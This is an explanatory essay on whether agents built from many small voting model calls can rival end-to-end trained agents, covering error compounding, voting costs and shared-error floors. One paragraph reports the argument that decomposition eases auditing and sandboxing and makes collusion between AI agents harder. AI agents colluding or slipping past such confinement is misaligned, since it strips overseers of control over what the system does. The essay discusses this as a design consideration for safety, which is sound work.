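# Can agents built from many small voting steps compete with agents trained end to end?

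## Two ways to build an agent for long tasks

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It calls a tool, such as a file reader or a search engine, receives the result and chooses the next action, until it treats the job as finished. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, separates the agent from the harness. The agent is the model plus the prompting that turns its output into actions, and the harness is the software around it that runs the tools, stores notes and handles retries.

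An end-to-end trained agent is a single model that learns by practicing whole tasks and then plans and acts over a long run. A massively decomposed agent splits the task into very small steps and gives each one to a separate model call, or microagent, with only the information that step needs. Usually, several microagents answer the same step and vote on the result. Supporters of the decomposed design consider it more reliable and safer, but it is not yet clear whether it can compete with end-to-end trained agents.

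One example of a long task is reconciling a small company's bank statement, which lists 300 transactions for the month, with its ledger, the company's own record of the same payments. The agent has to pair each bank line with a ledger entry, explain whatever is left over (such as a bank fee nobody recorded or an invoice somebody entered twice), and report a corrected balance.

### One agent, one growing context

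A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Its context is everything it receives before it generates the next token. *Frontier Radar #1*, a guide to agents from the news site The Decoder, describes the loop that nearly all agents run. The harness builds a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a tool call. When the model asks for a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the context and sends everything back to the model. In the ledger task, the context starts with little more than the instruction. By transaction 200, it holds both files and everything the agent has written about the first 199 transactions. This helps when a late refund explains an oddity on line 30.

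A growing history also costs money, because every new call sends it again. Providers charge by the token, usually at a higher rate for output (what the model generates) than for input (what it receives). If each transaction adds 200 tokens, the 300th call sends about 60,000 tokens of history, and the 300 calls together send about 9 million. Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching, which reuses the unchanged beginning of a prompt.

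A capable agent doesn't have to work line by line, though. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 160 bookkeeping tasks, 61 of them reconciliations, and includes excerpts from a run on a similar practice task. The model Muse-Spark-1.1 had to reconcile a law firm's record of costs it had advanced for clients. In 19 turns and 41 tool calls, it read the workpapers, filtered the general ledger by case, wrote a short program to look for stray bills, and reported that the balances agreed. It met 11 of 24 grading criteria. It missed the main error, $23,500 in contract lawyers' fees that the firm had booked as an expense instead of an advance, because it never opened the document that authorised recovering them.

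Developers teach agents this kind of conduct by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, a scoring rule returns a reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes what changes when the model practises whole tasks. In earlier reinforcement learning for language models, each episode was a single scored response. In the agentic version, the model takes many actions in an environment that changes as it acts. It earns a reward for completing the task, sometimes with smaller rewards for progress, and training maximises the expected sum, with later rewards discounted. For bookkeeping, the model would practise on thousands of ledgers and earn the full reward only for a correct reconciliation. Training would then strengthen the choices that led there, including the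 choice to open an unpromising file, without anyone having to write the steps down.

### The same ledger in three hundred pieces

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest definition of the opposite design. In a task of *s* steps, each model call handles *m* steps, so one call produces everything when *m* = *s*, and every step gets its own call when *m* = 1. In the second case, a template turns the current state into a prompt, the model answers, and a parser extracts the action and the new state, which go into the next prompt.

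The prompt for step 57 of the ledger task might then contain a matching rule, one bank line (14 March, $412.50, an office supplier) and the four unmatched ledger entries closest to it in amount. The microagent returns the number of one entry, or "no match". Ordinary code removes any matched entry from the list and builds prompt 58. Earlier answers affect that prompt only through the entries they removed. Meyerson and colleagues expect that the model will no longer have to cope with a long and mostly irrelevant history, and that a smaller, cheaper model may be good enough.

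The short step also makes voting practical. A language model produces probabilities for the next token, and the software samples from them at random, so the same prompt can yield different answers. The harness can run the prompt again and compare the results. Meyerson and colleagues use first-to-ahead-by-*k* voting, in which the harness keeps sampling until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. With *k* = 3, the vote ends if the first three answers match, but continues if they split two to one. Their system, MAKER, solved a puzzle of over a million steps this way without an error.

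However, someone has to divide the task into steps. Meyerson and colleagues assume that the steps are known in advance and that, at each one, the correct answer is more likely than any wrong one. The law firm's ledger shows how much depends on that assumption. A microagent could have classified the $23,500 correctly only if the designer had known to put the authorising document in its prompt. Without it, ten samples would probably have agreed on the wrong account, and voting can't correct an error that the samples share.

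At the other extreme, the "single agent" in the paper's mathematics is one call that writes out all *s* actions without feedback. An agent in a loop receives tool results as it goes and can change course, so a decomposed system that beats the single call may still lose to that agent.

### Why errors compound

Suppose a system gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake. It then gets all *s* steps right with probability *p^s*. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it completes a 1,000-step task correctly 37% of the time. It gets the 300-line ledger right 74% of the time at that accuracy, and 5% of the time at 99%.

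*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps a system can complete at a target success rate, ln(target)/ln(*p*), where *p* is the success rate per step. For a 50% target, that is 69 steps when *p* is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. Cutting the per-step error rate tenfold therefore allows a task about ten times as long. This favours neither design, since a developer can cut the error rate by voting on each step or by training a better model.

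Real systems depart from the formula in both directions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then showed them one word per turn and had them keep a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15. When they edited the history to contain only correct totals, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, and it fell further as they inserted more wrong ones. This suggests that both the long context and the model's own visible mistakes lowered accuracy. The effect of visible mistakes disappeared in models that generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, which weakens the case for giving each step a clean prompt. GPT-5 in that mode executed over 2,100 steps in a single turn.

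Evidence on longer and more varied tasks is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models on tasks of four lengths. One model, Qwen3 30B, solved 75.8% of the short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula *p^s* predicts 33.0%. The paper concludes that reliability decays faster than *p^s*, and *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) likewise reports that the risk of failure rises during a run. But the ten-model average in *Beyond pass@1* fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, where the formula predicts about 34%. This suggests that the typical model did better than the formula predicts, while the weaker models did worse.

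Part of the difference is that an agent can go back when it notices a wrong balance. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the original fault occurred at a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error turned up before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents catch their own errors. The findings do suggest that independence is the formula's weakest assumption, because one early mistake affects every later step. A vote at the faulty step might have stopped some of these errors, but it would have done little to fix a bad plan. In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the system would have repeated if restored from a checkpoint.

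### Between the two ends

Most systems that developers describe fall between the two extremes. The main distinction in Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* is between workflows, where predefined code directs the model calls, and agents, where the model directs its own process. A workflow for the ledger might pair all exact matches in code, use one model call to sort the leftovers into fees, duplicates and timing differences, and send each class to its own prompt. Voting is an ordinary option in workflows too.

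With an orchestrator, a model decides how to divide the task. It looks over the ledger, assigns supplier payments to one sub-agent and payroll to another, and merges their results. An agent that compresses its own context is even closer to the single-agent design. After 100 transactions, the harness replaces the history with a summary and the agent continues, though The Decoder notes that this can lose information. Some harnesses keep a progress file for the next session to read.

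Agents along this range differ in how much of the task each call receives, which *m* measures, and in who decides how to split the task. These vary independently, since a fixed workflow can contain very long calls and an orchestrator can assign tiny ones. Developers have also begun to train models to split their own work, so an agent that looks decomposed from outside can still be trained end to end.

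A small move from a single agent toward many may change results very little. Benchek and colleagues ran eight models in a plain loop and again in a harness that let the model launch sub-agents to read files in parallel, while changes to the accounting books were still made one at a time. The second harness raised the average share of grading criteria met by 1.2 percentage points, or 0.3 without one outlier. Claude-Fable-5 launched an average of 4.9 sub-agents per task and scored slightly lower than it did in the plain loop. The harness probably helped so little because the best models mostly failed in accounting judgment, which it did nothing to improve. The sub-agents ran full loops and did not vote, so this result does not test microagents.

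### Four measures of "competitive"

Cost per solved task is total spending divided by the number of tasks completed correctly. A system that costs $2 a run and succeeds half the time costs $4 per solved task. One that costs $3 a run and succeeds 90% of the time costs only $3.33 per solved task, even though each run is more expensive. Spending is a poor guide to quality. Under a $50 cap in the accounting benchmark, Claude-Fable-5 cost $32.36 per run and Muse-Spark-1.1 cost $5.25, but their scores were within four points of each other.

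Wall-clock time is the wait from request to result. Three hundred four-second calls take 20 minutes if they run one after another. If no call depends on another's result, they can all run at once and finish in a few seconds. The ledger task takes somewhere in between, because most bank lines have an obvious match but some can only be matched after others have been.

The third measure is the success rate at the reliability the user needs, which the usual headline figure can obscure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an agent completes at a stated rate, usually 50%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) shows that if the risk of failure is constant per minute of task, which is *p^s* in continuous form, the 50% horizon works like a radioactive half-life and the 80%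 horizon is about a third as long. The same formula puts the 99% horizon at one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon, so an agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% only on tasks of under nine minutes. A bookkeeper needs reliability closer to 99% than to 50%. On the accounting benchmark, the best model solved 21.5% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, but no model solved more than 2.6% in all eight. Both rates are low partly because the designers selected tasks that earlier models found hard, but voting is meant to close the gap between solving a task occasionally and solving it reliably.

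The last measure is the range of tasks each design can handle. The chain of microagents that reconciles this ledger cannot explain why travel spending rose in March unless somebody designs a second chain. An agent trained end to end can take the new request as a prompt, though it may do the task badly. A design can do well on one of the four measures and poorly on another. For example, a voting system might reconcile the ledger most reliably and still lose the contract because each new kind of task needs weeks of engineering.

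The comparison matters for safety because Meyerson and colleagues claim that decomposition reduces some risks. If every step has a narrow purpose, they argue, developers can strictly limit what each model call receives and what it can affect, which makes the system easier to audit and to sandbox (to confine so that mistakes do no outside harm). Separate agents working independently on each step would also find it harder to collude. And if small models can do most of the work, fewer tasks need the powerful models in which harmful behaviour is a greater worry. The argument explicitly assumes that important real problems can be divided in this way, and their experiments measured errors and cost, not safety. Any safety benefit also depends on developers and their customers choosing decomposition, and they base that choice in large part on the four measures.

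## What voting at every step costs, and where it stops helping

Most of the decomposed design's reputation comes from one run of one puzzle. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used MAKER to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

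### The million-step run

Each call to OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-mini model covered a single move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position of every disk and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The model returned its move and the resulting position. Its error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew.

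The harness requested at least three answers for each step, the first at temperature 0, where the model gives its most probable answer, and the others at 0.1, which allows slight variation. It accepted an answer only when that answer led by three votes. Before counting, it discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. They had noticed that a model that starts badly tends to reason in circles. Errors rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in ten once a response passed 700 tokens. In one sample, the model misread the position, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and kept re-examining them until it hit the token limit.

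The run finished without a wrong move. The first three votes settled most steps, and the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after that. A simpler rule, where the first answer to get three votes wins, would also have solved the puzzle.

### Why a lead of three was enough

Suppose, as the worst case, that all wrong samples give the same wrong answer. Each vote then raises the correct answer's lead by one with probability *p*, or lowers it by one with probability 1 − *p*, and voting stops when either side is *k* ahead. Mathematicians know this as the gambler's ruin problem. The correct answer wins with probability

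*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*),

which is the same as odds of (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* to one. Meyerson and colleagues measured an error rate of 0.0022 per step for gpt-4.1-mini, so a single sample is right with odds of 454 to one. A lead of two squares those odds, to about 206,000 to one, and a lead of three cubes them, to about 93 million to one.

To get all *s* steps right with probability *t*, the system needs a lead of

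*k* = ln(*t*^(−1/*s*) − 1) / ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), rounded up.

For a 95% chance of completing all 1,048,575 steps without an error, the numerator is −16.83 and the denominator is −6.12. The ratio is 2.75, which rounds up to a *k* of 3. With a lead of two, the system would make about five wrong decisions per run and would complete only 0.6% of runs without an error, compared with 98.9% with a lead of three.

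Each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds that a step is decided correctly by 454, so the required lead, *k*, grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. By the same formula, a lead of three would be enough for about 4.8 million steps and a lead of four for about 2 billion. Voting also helps on short tasks such as the 300-line ledger, where a lead of two raises the chance of a perfect result from 5% to 97% at 99% accuracy per line. These figures assume that samples fail independently.

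### What the million steps cost

On average, each sample adds 2*p* − 1 votes to the correct answer's lead, and the lead has to reach *k*. A step therefore takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) samples. If one sample costs *c*, the whole task costs about

*c* · *s* · *k* / (2*p* − 1).

Because *k* grows as ln *s*, the total grows as *s* ln *s*. Discarded answers raise the total further, since each one still takes a call. For gpt-4.1-mini, the formula gives 3.01 samples per step, or roughly 3.2 million calls in total.

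From trials on a random subset of steps, Meyerson and colleagues estimated that a full run would cost $1,700 with gpt-oss-20B (a small open model), $3,500 with gpt-4.1-mini and $71,200 with Anthropic's haiku-4.5. They used gpt-4.1-mini, though it was not the cheapest, because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one hosting the open model.

A bill of $3,500 is about 0.11 cents per call. The costs below use that same price, puzzle and 95% target, and change only the error rate.

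| Error rate per step | Lead needed | Calls per step | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 | 2.0 | $2,300 |
| 0.22% | 3 | 3.0 | $3,500 |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 | $4,700 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 | $11,600 |
| 30% | 20 | 50 | $58,000 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 | $244,000 |

The cost of voting only doubles as the error rate rises from 0.01% to 1%, so a developer choosing among accurate models should look mainly at price. Above 10%, the cost climbs steeply and depends mainly on the error rate, and at 50% voting stops working.

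This probably explains most of the bill for haiku-4.5. The models used similar numbers of tokens per step, so the twentyfold gap must come from token prices and extra votes. If a haiku-4.5 call cost three times as much as a gpt-4.1-mini call, the projection would imply about 20 calls per step and an error rate near 20%. The projected bill for gpt-4.1-mini was much lower than those for gpt-4.1-nano, which had the lowest token price of the proprietary models, and o3-mini, which had the lowest error rate. Even if the more expensive reasoning models never made a mistake, one call per step would cost more than gpt-4.1-mini's whole bill.

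Meyerson and colleagues suggest picking the model with the lowest *c*/*p*, but this rule of thumb works only among accurate models. Going from a 0.22% error rate to 40% raises *c*/*p* by two thirds but raises the actual cost seventyfold.

### Why not ten moves per call?

A call could just as well cover ten moves, or a hundred. Meyerson and colleagues argue against this because the cost of voting rises exponentially with *m*, the number of steps per call. Two samples count as agreeing only if they match at every move, and the chance that a sample gets *m* moves right is *p^m*. The expected cost becomes

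*c* · *s* · *k* / (*p*^(*m* − 1) · (2*p* − 1)).

How much longer calls raise the cost depends on the error rate. At an error rate of 0.0022 per move and a required lead of three votes, calls of ten moves cost 2% more than calls of one, and calls of 100 moves cost 24% more. Calls of 1,000 moves cost nine times as much, and calls of 10,000 cost more than three billion times as much. The growth is exponential, but the increase stays small until a call covers about 450 moves, which is one divided by the error rate. By the same formula, calls of 50 moves would cost 11% more, but they might recover that by sending the rules and the strategy once instead of 50 times. The formula is therefore a good reason to avoid very long calls but a weak reason to limit each call to one move. The case for single-move calls has to rest on a model making fewer mistakes per move when it sees only one.

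Requiring answers to match exactly works for the Towers of Hanoi, where each position has one correct next move under the strategy and one way to write it down. It works badly for other tasks. Two correct 50-line programs will almost never be identical, and neither will two good explanations of why a balance is off, so exact matching would count them as competing answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but this adds calls and a new source of error.

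For code, a remedy that takes less compute is to compare what the programs do. Some coding systems already run many candidate programs and take a majority vote on their outputs. If a test can recognise a correct result, no vote is needed, because the step ends when the first sample passes. Where one mistake ruins the whole chunk, the expected number of attempts is 1/*p^m*, which still grows exponentially with the chunk's length. But a test also accepts a correct result when the agent made a mistake and fixed it along the way, so the success rate on a long chunk can be far higher than *p^m*.

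### Voting or starting over

By the same reasoning, a single agent can do without voting if there is a reliable check for the finished task. It runs from beginning to end, takes the check, and starts again if it fails. With a success rate of *p^s* per run, it needs 1/*p^s* runs on average. Voting takes the equivalent of *k*/(2*p* − 1) runs. The next table compares the two at an error rate of 0.001 per step. The voting system has a 95% target, which requires a lead of two at every length shown.

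| Steps | Chance that one run succeeds | Cost of rerunning, in runs | Cost of voting, in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 690 | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 22,000 | 2.0 |

Voting with a lead of two takes about as much computation as two runs of the single agent. Rerunning the single agent until it succeeds also takes about two runs when it succeeds half the time, which happens near 690 steps. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.0001, this break-even point rises to about 6,900 steps.

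The comparison assumes that a step costs the same in both designs, that both have the same error rate, and that neither recovers from mistakes. An agent that notices and repairs some of its errors stays competitive on longer tasks than the table shows, while one whose error rate rises as its context fills falls behind on shorter ones.

It also assumes a check that never passes a bad result. Suppose the check passes 5% of failed runs. At 1,000 steps, 92% of the accepted results are correct. At 10,000 steps, fewer than one in 1,000 are, because correct runs have become much rarer than false passes. Bank reconciliation has an imperfect check like this, which is that the unexplained difference must be zero. The check would catch a forgotten bank fee, but it would miss two payments of the same amount that were each matched to the other's invoice. Voting has an advantage for work like this because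 it needs no final check.

Checks along the way help a single agent a great deal. With a reliable test after every 100 steps, it repeats only the stretch that failed. At an error rate of 0.001 per step, it uses 1.1 times the tokens of a single run, however long the task, which is about half as many as voting uses. Voting is worth the extra tokens when a task is long and nobody can easily test the intermediate results.

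### A puzzle that a short program solves

The Towers of Hanoi is not such a task, because ordinary code can check every move and a program of a few lines can print the entire solution. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, but reply that they wanted a controlled test of how many dependent steps a system built on language models can get right in a row, not a way to produce solutions. The puzzle suits that purpose because its length is adjustable and the correct answer at every step is known.

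That is a fair defence of the puzzle as a test of voting, but it supports less well their claim to have shown a "multi-agent advantage", a problem that a system of many agents can solve and a single agent can't. The single agent in that comparison had no tools. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a study of isolated steps in two puzzles, cites an earlier finding that the models that fail to write out a long solution can write a Python function that generates it. An end-to-end trained agent with a code interpreter would probably finish the 20-disk puzzle in a couple of calls.

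Another objection is that the prompt contained the strategy, so no microagent had to plan. Meyerson and colleagues did this on purpose. They distinguish insight, which is finding a plan, from execution, which is carrying it out, and they wanted to study execution alone so they could tell where failures came from. They add that the models suggest this strategy most often when asked. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the lab's account for a general audience, also describes MAKER as executing a known plan and leaves planning and idea generation for later work. The result is therefore about execution, and if the strategy had been wrong, every voter would have received the same wrong strategy.

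A second system takes a first step toward planning. Some agents propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve. On multiplication with gpt-4.1-mini, adding votes raised the share of correct answers to 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that voting can improve the splitting as well as the steps, though multiplication has exact answers and a well-known way to split it up, and a calculator can do it for free.

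The objection about short programs is much weaker when each step requires judgment about language. A few lines of code can't decide whether a bank line reading "ref 2217 less credit" belongs to a particular invoice. But several samples are also most likely to make the same mistake on ambiguous steps like this one, which makes voting less useful there.

### Errors that every sample shares

Whether voting works depends on how errors are distributed across steps, which an average error rate doesn't show. If a model has a 0.22% chance of failing at each of a million steps, voting until one answer leads by three votes will almost certainly get it through all of them. If it instead always fails at 0.22% of the steps and never at the others, the average is the same, but voting can't fix the roughly 2,300 steps where it fails.

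MAKER came closest to this at step 10,241, which took 18 rounds of voting. The correct move was to shift disk 2. In the wrong samples that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of its peg, for the top disk and concluded that it could place disk 13 there. The illegal move was the same in these samples, but the resulting position was written in two different ways, so they counted as separate candidates in the vote. Exact matching probably helped here by splitting the votes for the wrong move. After the decision, Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples and found that the correct answer continued to pull ahead. They found no apparent reason why a few steps had much higher error rates than the rest.

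Before the run, the researchers checked for shared errors by answering 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and no step came out wrong both times. But a true rate of about three in 10,000, or some 300 such steps in the full puzzle, could still have produced this result. In the full run, when overlong and misformatted answers were counted, the first two votes were both wrong on considerably more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. Discarding those answers (red-flagging) removed much of the excess but barely changed the average error rate, so it helped mainly by reducing shared errors.

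Even so, some shared errors may survive any number of votes. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) model each step as having its own hidden failure rate, with samples independent once that rate is fixed. As the number of votes grows, the majority settles on the right answer at steps where the failure rate is below one half and on a wrong answer at steps where it is above. The error rate that remains is the share of steps above one half.

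To calculate the floor, one has to know how the samples depend on each other. The simplest case is a common shock: with probability *ρ*, all samples copy a single draw, and otherwise they are independent. If a single sample fails at rate *ε*, the floor is then *ρε*. For a failure rate of 5.5% and a correlation of 0.12, that comes to 0.7%. Other kinds of dependence can produce the same two numbers and a higher floor, but never higher than

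*ρε*(1 − *ε*) / (*ρε*(1 − *ε*) + (½ − *ε*)²),

which is 3.1% here. Anchan and Sen chose these values as an illustration, on the scale of what they had observed in a small pilot.

An error floor of 0.7% would be excellent for a single question, but over the 300 lines of the ledger it limits the chance of a perfect result to about 14%, however many votes are taken. For a million steps, Anchan and Sen show that the remaining failure rate per step has to be around one in a million or lower, and that the handoff between steps must lose almost no information. MAKER met the second condition by passing on the complete position of the disks. Anchan and Sen's floor is somewhat pessimistic for open-ended answers because it treats all wrong answers as one bloc, whereas at step 10,241 the wrong votes were split among different answers.

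Another theoretical paper, *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), predicts that decomposition and cross-checking drive the error rate of a long chain close to zero. It presents MAKER as an example, but describes the match as structural only. Its theory covers agents that fail to deliver an answer but not agents that confidently deliver a wrong one, so it has little bearing on shared errors.

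If more votes stop helping, the developer could instead spend the tokens on letting one call reason for longer. Anchan and Sen compare *N* samples with a single call that gets *N* times the thinking budget. Longer thinking also has an error floor, because some errors remain however long the model reasons. For large *N*, the method with the lower floor wins. In the example above, voting is sure to win if the thinking floor is over 3.1%. In another of their examples, a single call fails 16.1% of the time, and unlimited thinking would reduce that to 8%. Under a common shock, voting then wins as long as the correlation between samples is less than about 0.5. The thinking curve in that example is an assumption, and the theorem covers large numbers of samples, whereas MAKER usually drew three.

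Drawing the votes from different models can lower the correlation, provided the models fail at different steps. Pushkin and Abbé measured this on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. They sampled every step many times and compared how each model's errors were distributed over the steps. The differences between models were significantly larger than those between repeated samples of one model, so the models mostly had trouble with different steps. A mixed panel of voters therefore looks promising, but they didn't test one, and a single puzzle is weak evidence. The two models whose mistakes they describe both lose count in long rows of identical checkers, although o4-mini tends to leave one out and GPT-5.2 tends to add one. A mixed panel might still help there, since the wrong answers would not match.

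### When one hard step ends the run

Checkers Jumping starts with *n* red checkers on one side of a row, *n* blue ones on the other, and an empty cell between them. The player swaps the two groups by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. With 13 checkers a side, that is 195 moves, compared with MAKER's million. Pushkin and Abbé supplied the strategy, used a separate model call for each move, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes, but did not use red-flagging.

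With o4-mini, this system solved the puzzle in 76% of runs at *n* = 11, 16% at *n* = 12 and none at *n* = 13. GPT-5.2 solved it in 20% of runs at *n* = 13, 100% at 14, none at 15, 96% at 16 and none at 17. Most steps had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, and whether it finished depended on whether its path included one of them. If errors had just accumulated with length, its success rate would have fallen steadily. At a step where the model is usually wrong, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. The next call then receives the wrong board and has no way to detect the error. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

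The remedy, also called LEAD, restores some context. At each step, the harness collects a batch of independent answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, it has the model play eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then chooses the current move by a vote among the remaining sequences. Starting one move earlier gives the model some context when it reaches the hard step, and playing ahead may expose a mistake that becomes apparent only a few moves later.

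The table gives the results for o4-mini, with cost per solved task measured in tokens.

| Checkers per side | Voting: success | Voting: tokens per solved puzzle | LEAD: success | LEAD: tokens per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 76% | 1.3 million | 100% | 3.8 million |
| 12 | 16% | 7.9 million | 56% | 10.0 million |
| 13 | 0% | none solved | 76% | 9.2 million |

LEAD succeeds more often than voting at every size, but it uses four to five times as many tokens per run. Where a final check is available, rerunning the voting system would take fewer tokens at *n* = 11 and even at *n* = 12. LEAD is worth the extra tokens only once voting has no chance of success, and the difference can be large. With 17 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles using LEAD, at 43.5 million tokens per run against 2.1 million for voting.

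Part of the difficulty comes from the experiment's ban on tools. Nearly all of o4-mini's errors occurred when it wrote out the new board, rather than when it chose the move. A line of code could update the board perfectly, but Pushkin and Abbé wanted to study what the models can do unaided. They suspect that just numbering the checkers would help. Their results are strong evidence that voting can't correct a step that a model consistently gets wrong. They are weaker evidence of how often a practical system would meet such a step, since its designers would leave the bookkeeping to code.

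GPT-5.2 also did better on the larger puzzles with a much looser design, in which it played as many moves as it chose and then started afresh from the position it had reached. Results on its hardest step at *n* = 15 suggest why. The model got that move right half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier and played through.

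## When several short contexts beat one long one

GPT-5.2's trouble with that move suggests that a microagent can have too little context. Sinha and colleagues' experiment, in which models kept a running total, suggests that a model can also have too much. Some theorists have proved that a single agent does at least as well as any team of agents with the same information, while others have proved that a team's advantage grows without limit as tasks get longer. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions.

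### Why one agent should be enough

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that agents in a team pass to each other. The team produces *M* from *C*, and processing can't add information about the answer, so

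*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Whatever the agent that receives *M* does with it, an agent holding *C* could write the same message itself and then do the same thing. The lowest error rate achievable with *C* is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable with *M*.

This inequality compares the best possible use of *C* with the best possible use of *M*. It doesn't cover a model that uses a long context badly, and Tran and Kiela state this assumption as "perfect context utilization". The inequality doesn't include the token budget, which only their experiments hold equal. *PACE* (2026), a study of how to divide computation among agents, likewise limits the result to cases where the total budget is fixed and a longer context doesn't weaken the single agent's reasoning.

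The experiments tested four models on questions that require linking several facts, with thinking budgets from 100 to 10,000 tokens. The single agent could spend the whole budget in one call. In the closest team design, a pipeline, several workers shared the budget and passed messages from one to the next. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, and the pipeline answered 37.9%. At 10,000 tokens, the single agent still led the pipeline by four points, but three other team designs came within one point of the single agent. In those designs, agents debated, took different roles or answered independently.

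Part of the pipeline's loss came from passing work from one step to the next. On the harder question set, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 questions right as a single agent but wrong as a pipeline, and the reverse happened on 72. In 23 of the 124, the right answer appeared in the pipeline's reasoning but not in its final answer.

The budget rules could have biased this comparison in either direction. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Tran and Kiela gave each worker a fixed share of the budget, which was less generous to the team than a common pool would have been. But they also favored the team by counting very little of the work done by its planner and the agent that merged the answers against its budget.

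Tran and Kiela then damaged the context on purpose, using one model and a budget of 1,000 tokens. When they masked 70% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the pipeline overtook the single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. The irrelevant sentences are much closer to what accumulates in a real agent's history, so these tests show that the pipeline can overtake the single agent, but not that this happens in ordinary long runs.

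Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) use decision theory in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. In the version Anchan and Sen discuss, they prove that a network of agents can't beat a central decision maker with all the same information if no agent obtains new information from outside, such as a tool result. The proof assumes that the central decision maker reasons perfectly and has no limit on how much it can take in.

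In a later version, Ao and colleagues write the risk of a wrong decision as *V*(*H*) + *e*(*H*), where *H* is the information at hand, *V* is the lowest risk anyone could achieve with it, and *e* is the extra risk from using it imperfectly. The dominance proofs are about *V*. They leave out *e*, which increases when a model overlooks line 30 because its context has grown to 60,000 tokens.

### Why more agents should help

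Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a task by its depth *d*, the number of reasoning steps, and its width *w*, the number of different abilities each step requires. If each ability succeeds with probability *q*, a single agent gets a step right with probability *σ* = *q^w* and the whole task with probability *σ^d*. In the team, *N* agents answer independently, and an aggregator picks the correct answer with probability *r* whenever at least one agent has found it. Anchan and Sen note that the proofs apply *r* at every step, which makes the team's success rate

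[*r*(1 − (1 − *σ*)^*N*)]^*d*.

With *σ* = 0.9, three agents and *r* = 0.99, the team gets each step right 98.9% of the time. It completes a ten-step task 90% of the time, compared with 35% for the single agent. At 100 steps the rates are 33% and 0.003%, so the team is about 12,000 times as likely to succeed. This ratio grows without limit as the task gets longer, even though the team's success rate falls.

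In their experiments with debating agents built on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, the team's relative gain also rose with depth and width, though the mathematics problems were only two to four levels deep.

This theorem is about voting, and the limits on voting apply to it, although it is often read as support for splitting tasks. The team wins because it gets *N* tries at every step, with no limit on the budget and no shared errors. No agent splits the task or passes a summary to another, and the single agent is exactly as accurate per step as each member of the team, however long the task gets. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a fresh context is better than a long one.

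### The attention tax and the handoff tax

Anchan and Sen account for how a model's accuracy changes as its context fills, which both sides hold constant. They measure failure by log-loss, *g* = −ln(1 − *ε*), where *ε* is the chance that a step fails. When *ε* is small, *g* is nearly equal to it, so a 2% failure rate is a log-loss of about 0.02. Log-loss is useful because, if steps fail independently, their log-losses add up to −ln of the chance that every step in the task succeeds.

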